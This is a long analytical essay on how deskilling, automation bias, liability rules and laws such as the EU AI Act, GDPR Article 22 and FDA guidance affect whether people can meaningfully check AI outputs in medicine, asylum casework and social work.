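A person who checks a model's work must know enough to recognise a mistake. An experienced doctor may lose that ability when a system does the work for her, which is called deskilling. A trainee who has had the system from the start may never acquire it. The trainee's problem takes longer to appear, because for some years the hospital still employs people who learned without the system. It may also be harder to fix, because the trainee has no earlier level of skill to return to.

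Either problem weakens human oversight of the model. A hospital that relies on doctors to catch a model's errors assumes they will keep the skill to do so after years of working with it.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence of deskilling, though it studied an image detector, not a language model. Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced a tool that marks possible growths on the live video. The clinics used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after the tool was introduced.

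The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they began using the AI tool, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After that, they found one in 22.4% of 648 examinations on days without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the tool become less focused and less motivated without it.

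The study was observational and had no comparison group of clinics that continued without AI, so other changes could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In comments collected in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubted that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

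The two groups of patients also differed. The later group was slightly younger, which should lower detection, and included more men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. But the clinics had no record of why more than a third of the patients were examined, so the groups may have differed in ways the adjustment missed.

The fall was also uneven. Detection by the five female doctors dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. Detection by the 14 male doctors dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. The five women therefore account for about two-thirds of the overall fall. The clinics with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, and unusually high rates over three months tend to come down anyway.

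The detection rate on days *with* AI was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%, although that difference could be due to chance. A general cause such as workload would explain a drop on these days too, but so would doctors having stopped searching for themselves. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so there is no sign that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths.

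### Later colonoscopy studies

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using a polyp detector. They counted only polyps of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

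| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first and last periods. This is reassuring, but the uncertainty for the experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall from 28% to about 23%. They also gained nothing from the detector, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning over those two years, which could hide a loss of skill.

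Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish ones still used it on other days. Perhaps the tool reduces attention only while doctors are using it regularly. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), counts against this. It covered a hospital that had detectors in half its examination rooms for three years, and detection in the rooms without them did not decline. But ordinary improvement over the three years could again have masked a loss.

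*Augmentation or erosion* treats the Polish result as a hypothesis to test, which seems right. All three studies also concern spotting things in an image. Finding the gap in a case summary is a different skill, so the studies are only indirect evidence about language models.

### Students who practise with a chatbot

Randomised experiments provide better evidence that people can fail to learn a skill when a language model does the work. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or AI.

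During practice, some classes had only books and notes. Others could also chat with plain GPT-4. The rest had a guarded tutor, a version of GPT-4 that was given teachers' solutions and lists of common mistakes and told to offer hints without revealing the answer.

| Average score out of 100, adjusted | Books and notes | Plain chat | Guarded tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with any help allowed | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
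| Exam, unaided | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

The plain chat raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The guarded tutor more than doubled practice scores and had little effect on exam scores. It avoided the harm, but the gains in practice produced no measurable learning.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the chatbot as a "crutch", asking for solutions they should have worked out themselves. Its wrong answers do not seem to be the main reason exam scores fell. The working-paper version of the study, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that GPT-4 gave the right answer only 51% of the time when asked for it directly, but the damage to exam scores was not significantly greater on the kinds of problem it got wrong more often.

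The students with the plain chat did not notice that they had learned less, and those with the tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. The exam came straight after practice, so the trial did not measure how much the students remembered months later.

### Programmers learning a new tool

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a similar test with 52 adults, mostly freelance or professional software developers. The participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a package of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half could use an assistant, built on GPT-4o, that was able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

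The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. This difference is given in the paper as 17%, but 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. The group was also not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was widest on debugging (finding and diagnosing errors), the skill a person most needs to check a model's code. Programmers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned.

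Results varied a lot with how people used the assistant:

| What they did | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
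| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach. Better or more curious programmers may ask more questions, so telling everyone to ask about concepts might not raise scores to 65%.

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether assistance harms learning. In a reading task with 168 people, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people who had used AI skipped more of the later problems and solved 76% of them without it, compared with 89% for people who never had it. But Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, reported that access to AI raised undergraduates' test scores by 0.25 standard deviations, and that the gain remained a week later.

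The results may conflict because the AI took over different parts of the work. Contractor and Reyes had students write an essay on an unfamiliar topic, then tested their knowledge of it without help. Students with AI spent less time writing and more time looking for information. The Turkish students had the AI solve problems for them, and the exam tested problem-solving. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this kind of explanation plausible but unproven, because researchers have randomly assigned people to tools but not to ways of thinking.

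### A mathematical model of the reviewer

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, looks at experts who still have their skill but use less of it when they start from a model's answer. The example is safety engineering, in which people try to list every way a machine could hurt someone. Let *q* be the share of hazards the AI finds, *h* the share an engineer would find alone, and *s* the fraction of her ability that she still applies after reading the AI's list. Together they find

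*q* + (1 − *q*) × *s* × *h*.

Siddique gets *s* by multiplying four numbers. The AI's list narrows what the engineer looks for (0.8), checking the list leaves her little effort for searching (0.3), she drops some hazards because the AI did not mention them (0.7), and managers shorten the schedule (0.6). This makes *s* about 0.1. If the AI finds 65% of hazards and the engineer alone would find 85%, the two together find only 68%.

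Siddique chose these values as illustrations, and nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The 68% is therefore not evidence that AI makes safety analysis worse. The paper also assumes that the four effects multiply. What does follow from the formula is that starting from the AI's list does harm unless the AI finds enough to make up for what the engineer stops finding. With these values, it would have to find about 84% of hazards by itself. (The paper gives 74%, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

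The paper's comparison of working methods is less reliable. Its 88% figure for engineers and AI who work separately and pool their findings assumes three engineers, while the 68% figure assumes one. With one engineer, the pooling formula gives 84%. That is less than she would find alone, which makes no sense if pooling only adds findings.

Siddique treats the engineer's skill as fixed and only speculates about how it changes over time, but the formulas can show the effect of a loss. Suppose the share she could find alone fell from 85% to 60%. The combined result would drop from 68% to 67% if she starts from the AI's list, and from 90% to 73% if she works first and then asks the AI for gaps. On these assumptions, an organisation whose staff always start from the AI's output would hardly notice them losing their skill.

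### Unaided work and regular tests

One remedy is to schedule regular work without the system. Similarly, according to Bastani and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to minimise their use of autopilot so that they could still fly safely if it failed.

The medical evidence that regular days without AI prevent deskilling is weak. The Polish clinics in effect already had such days, since the AI was off for nearly half the examinations after its introduction, and detection fell in those examinations. If deskilling caused the fall, the unaided days did not prevent it, and if workload was the cause, the study provides little evidence about whether such days help. The Japanese results look better, but neither study compared doctors who had unaided days with doctors who had none.

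Unaided work would probably help more if it came with feedback. A doctor who misses a growth on a day without AI usually doesn't find out. Her hospital could run the detector on the recording afterwards and show her what she missed. A caseworker could likewise write her own summary of some interviews before seeing the model's. People could also practise on simulators that give feedback.

People told to work without AI may also use it anyway. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without it did so, and in a later pilot with stricter warnings, about 25% still did. Switching the system off, as the Polish clinics did, is more reliable than asking people not to use it.

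Periodic testing is worthwhile because people judge their own learning poorly, as the Turkish students did. *Augmentation or erosion* recommends measuring clinicians' performance directly, both with and without AI. Routine results are too noisy to show whether an individual doctor's skill has declined. To detect a fall from 28% to 22% reliably, a clinic would need about 800 examinations by the same doctor both before and after, and the Polish doctors averaged about 40. A test using prepared cases with known errors would need far fewer. Clinicians who have lost skill would still need practice to regain it.

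For trainees, the better-supported measure is to have the model give hints instead of answers, which prevented most of the harm in the Turkish trial. This may take little extra time, since the programmers who asked the assistant only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who had it write everything.

### Which skills can safely lapse?

Some skills are not worth preserving. Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering the exact wording of commands will matter less as AI writes more code, but that people will still need to read and debug code to check it. People may also use the time they save to learn something else. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described using AI to do work they couldn't do before. But we can't tell from developers' accounts of what they have gained which of their old skills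 they could do without.

One could make the same argument about colonoscopy, where a doctor's unaided eye might matter less if the detector is usually on. Budzyń and colleagues cite pooled trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If AI had raised the Polish rate by that much, from 28.4% to 36.5%, while unaided detection fell to 22.4%, the clinics would have found adenomas in more patients than before, provided they used AI in at least 43% of examinations. But the actual rate with AI on was 25.3%, so on those figures they would have found adenomas in fewer patients than before, however often they used it. Budzyń and colleagues add that the trials may have overstated the benefit, because the doctors in the comparison groups may already have been relying on AI.

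Letting a skill lapse is reasonable if the system does the job better than a practised person on the organisation's own cases, is available whenever the work can't wait, and makes mistakes that can be caught without that skill. Remembering commands meets these conditions fairly easily, because a program with a mistyped command usually fails to run. Reading an asylum interview for the one fact that decides the claim does not meet them, because if the caseworker loses that skill, probably nobody else will notice that the summary left the fact out.

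An organisation that lets a skill lapse could still keep a few people in practice. They could test the system, and teach the skill again if the system gets worse or the organisation has to stop using it.

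## Who is responsible for a decision made with a model, and what does the law require?

Organisations that use models for serious decisions mostly keep the same legal arrangement, in which the system advises and a named person decides. The Home Office says that a caseworker decides every asylum claim, and a doctor who consults ChatGPT still signs the diagnosis. If the decision is wrong, the person who signed it is the obvious person to blame. Yet she probably didn't choose the system, may never have seen its error rate, and can't change how it works or how many cases she has to finish in a day. Her employer and the developer, whose names aren't on the decision, have far more control over those things.

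### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the operator of an automated system can end up taking the blame for its failures, which protects the system instead of the operator. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct reading of the water level, so they had to infer it from a tank that stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident, and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed "human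 error" in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but objects that the focus on them let designers, managers and regulators escape much of the blame.

A caseworker whose summary leaves out a claimant's detention is in a similar position, because nothing on her screen looks wrong.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them. Such rules may then do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the person who reviews it, and blame that person when the system fails. According to Spatola, in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), human review is still becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector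 AI policy.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. This puts the burden on the institution, which has the resources to run a trial, rather than on the caseworker. It would also slow the adoption of useful tools. His view of human reviewers seems a little too bleak, since people do catch some errors, but he is right that having a reviewer doesn't show how many errors are caught.

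The main argument for making a named person responsible for a decision is that someone has to deal with appeals. Suppose an agency refuses a claim, and the claimant then finds a document that the model never processed. She needs someone with the power to read it, change the decision and give reasons that a court can test. This is a good argument for having a responsible person, but not for making that person solely responsible. An official can have a duty to correct a bad decision while the agency and the developer remain liable for a bad tool.

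### What the EU AI Act says about automation bias

The EU's AI Act is unusual among laws in naming automation bias. Article 14, in the version on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers, the companies that supply these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to keep in mind that people may follow the output automatically or trust it too much, which the Act calls "automation bias".

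For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But if lawmakers consider this second check disproportionate, EU or national law can waive it in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the fields where a false match could do the most harm.

The duty on automation bias is weak, because providers only have to make it possible for people to be aware of the bias, and no one has to show that over-reliance has fallen. A provider could plausibly argue that a warning and a training module meet this duty, though wrong advice still misled the trained physicians in the first Lahore trial.

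Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find that the Act requires the provider to enable awareness of automation bias, but the heavy caseloads and short deadlines that cause it come from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. They also found nothing in the legislative history to explain why automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act mentions. They suggest that the technical standards under the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI. That would at least give a regulator something to test, since it is hard to prove that a reviewer was insufficiently aware of her own bias.

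The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The amendment came into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) also lists a transitional rule that sets a deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities that are already in use.

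### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The exceptions are when the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

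The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder for organisations to get around the word "solely" by having somebody click "approve" in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for her data. It told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions. Those clients generally don't have the information needed to explain a score, so neither company could or would tell her why she had been turned down.

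The court ruled that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. It reasoned that if only the lender's final step counted as a decision, companies could avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between them. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless an exception applied, and people could demand meaningful information about the logic behind it.

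The same reasoning could apply to a model that rates benefit claims for officials who nearly always follow the rating. It is much less clear that the reasoning covers a summary, which contains no score or recommendation, even if the summary influences the decision just as much.

The judgment also doesn't define "strongly", and the rate at which people follow a system is an unreliable measure of oversight. Suppose officials follow a model in 97 of 100 cases. Their review was perfect if the three recommendations they rejected were the model's only errors, but it made the decisions worse if those three were right and the model was wrong in three others. The legal test concerns how much the score influences the outcome, which matters to someone who wants an explanation, but it can't show how well the officials review the model's recommendations.

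### Software that a doctor can check

American medical-device law depends partly on whether a clinician can check the software's advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software, but Congress exempted some decision support in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exemption. The software must meet four conditions:

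1. It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's judgement and does not replace or direct it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

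Software that advises patients directly does not qualify. Software that gives a professional a single recommendation would normally fail the third condition, but the FDA says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Estimates future heart risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Estimates the risk of a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours |
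| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Analyses the scan to produce the findings |
| Suggests a care pathway for chronic back pain | Suggests one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Proposes diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and lab results | Gives a definitive diagnosis from images or waveforms |

The last row on the left describes much of what doctors ask language models to do.

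Urgent uses fail the fourth condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. The FDA adds that automation bias increases when action is urgent. The pathology experiment only partly supports this, since a countdown gave the AI's estimates more influence but didn't make over-reliance more frequent. The guidance doesn't define "time-critical", as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out, so a developer has to guess whether a decision due within the hour counts.

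To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data they tested it on and what is missing from the patient's record. This information is useful to doctors, but because the condition concerns what the software is intended to let them do, a developer can meet it without showing that doctors catch the software's mistakes. The FDA says only that developers may in some cases need to test usability. In Spitzer's study, radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw its reasoning as when they didn't. An error-injection trial would better test whether independent review works.

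The FDA's guidance is non-binding, and the agency issued it without seeking public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call the lack of public comment unusual for changes of this size, and quote the FDA commissioner's aim to "cut unnecessary regulation". Reducing regulation may well bring useful tools to doctors sooner, but no regulator checks the advice from exempt software before it reaches a doctor, so more depends on her judgment.

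### The legal risk of disagreeing with AI

A doctor who overrules an AI system and turns out to be wrong may face more legal trouble than if there had been no system. Bettelheim's November Axios report, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026), describes research on this by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues, whose main study came out in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), the researchers gave more than 1,300 members of the public two invented lawsuits against a radiologist, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest. They randomly varied what participants read about AI, then asked whether the radiologist was liable.

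| What participants read about the brain bleed | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and a stated share of its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time. With about 260 people per group, the 6-point difference between the first two rows could be due to chance, but the 17-point rise when the AI found the bleed probably is not. In the chest case, where the radiologist missed a lung cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Telling participants how often the AI is wrong helped the radiologist in that situation too.

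Juries see a skewed sample of the disagreements between doctors and AI. Suppose an AI flags 1,000 scans, and a radiologist correctly dismisses 900 of the flags but also dismisses one real bleed. Nobody sues over the 900, so a jury hears only about the missed bleed and that the AI had flagged it. Ordering another scan for all 901 patients would have protected the radiologist, but 900 of those scans would have been unnecessary. Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine, which raises costs and makes patients anxious. An extra scan is sometimes good medicine, but the legal risk pushes radiologists to order one whether or not it is.

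The same team found that the radiologist's routine also affects whether jurors side with the patient. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment with 282 mock jurors and the same brain-bleed case. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, he read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. He missed the bleed in both. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, reports that 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient after the single reading and 74 of 140 (52.9%) after the double one. Penn State describes this as "almost 50%" more likely, but these counts give 41%.

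The second figure is close to the 56% in the earlier study when nobody mentioned AI, so reading the scan first may remove most of the penalty. The experiment can't show whether jurors were swayed by the second reading or by the radiologist having formed his own view. It also tested only a case where the AI was right. AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, notes that nobody knows whether a double reading would help when the AI misses something. Reading the scan first is also a form of cognitive forcing, so a hospital might adopt it for legal reasons even if it did little for patients, and would have to pay for the extra time.

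### Does the penalty extend to treatment?

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, studied a treatment decision. They included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, whereas American juries consist of laypeople. Participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer who came to harm after a doctor gave her either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the dose she received or the other one. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

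| Participants | Standard dose, AI for it | Standard dose, AI against it | Non-standard dose, AI for it | Non-standard dose, AI against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip.)

For Americans, the AI's support was worth about 0.4 points whichever dose the doctor gave, slightly more than the 0.3 points for giving standard care. The German doctors gave the AI's support the most weight when the dose was non-standard. Some legal scholars had feared that malpractice law would stop doctors from following unusual AI advice. These results suggest otherwise, as did an earlier American experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

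Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that doctors have a strong incentive to follow AI advice that matches standard care. The incentive may be weaker than they suggest, because all the averages are above the midpoint of the scale and most of the differences are under half a point. The researchers also excluded more than 40% of the people they recruited, for not finishing the survey or failing attention checks. But the direction of the results agrees with the radiology studies, which used a different kind of case.

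All of this evidence comes from people reading short descriptions, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other. Bettelheim reports that there are few legal precedents, and that the American Medical Association called in November 2026 for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Such laws would help a doctor who followed bad advice but might not help a radiologist who overruled good advice, in which case they would make agreeing with the AI even safer by comparison. The association also proposed that developers carry liability insurance and disclose performance data. These proposals seem better targeted, since mock jurors were more lenient when they knew how often the AI was wrong.

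### Professional responsibility in social work

A social worker can face professional and legal consequences for a bad record. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports the Ada Lovelace Institute's warning that these consequences can follow from errors made by transcription tools. Holding her responsible for a false statement in her notes is fair up to a point, because she was at the visit and can correct the draft.

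But her employer chose the tool and decides how much time she has. The magazine describes a manager who wanted to know whether AI would let staff make two home visits a day instead of one. If the extra visit uses up the time for checking, the manager shares the blame for the errors that get through. James Arrowsmith, a partner at Browne Jacobson, the law firm that published *AI transcription in social work records* (2026), says a draft may be at least 95% accurate and that the risk lies in the rest. At 95% accuracy, a note of 40 sentences could contain two wrong ones, and the social worker doesn't know which they are.

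The institute wants regulators and councils to set out "clear accountability structures". To be useful, these would have to specify who tests the tool before staff use it, how much time staff get to check a draft, and who is responsible for an error that a careful social worker would have missed.

### What a meaningful review would require

A reviewer first needs enough time to check each file. If a proper check takes 20 minutes and the daily quota allows only 10, she cannot check every file properly, whatever oversight the law requires. Managers should therefore measure how long a proper check takes before they set the quota.

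A caseworker also needs the original evidence, including the parts the model left out. SCHUFA's clients had a score without the reasons for it, so they could follow or ignore it but not check it. A caseworker who has the full transcript can check the model's output against it, provided she has time to read it.

Reviewers need the authority to overrule the system in practice as well as on paper. Article 14 requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to disregard the output, but a reviewer who needs a supervisor's signature each time, or who expects trouble if she is wrong, will do so less often than she should. Recording her own view before she sees the system's output would give her some protection, if real juries behave like mock juries. She would also have some protection if her decision to override were judged on what she knew at the time.

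Finally, the organisation needs records of how often reviewers overrule the system and how often they are right to. If an audit finds that a model is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers overrule it in only 2%, they are missing at least eight in ten of its errors. A higher override rate would not prove that reviewers are doing well, since they might be rejecting good advice, so auditors have to sample both accepted and overruled cases. Managers can see these figures even though a single caseworker can't, and if they keep using a system after learning that reviewers miss most of its errors, they should be held responsible for the errors that follow.
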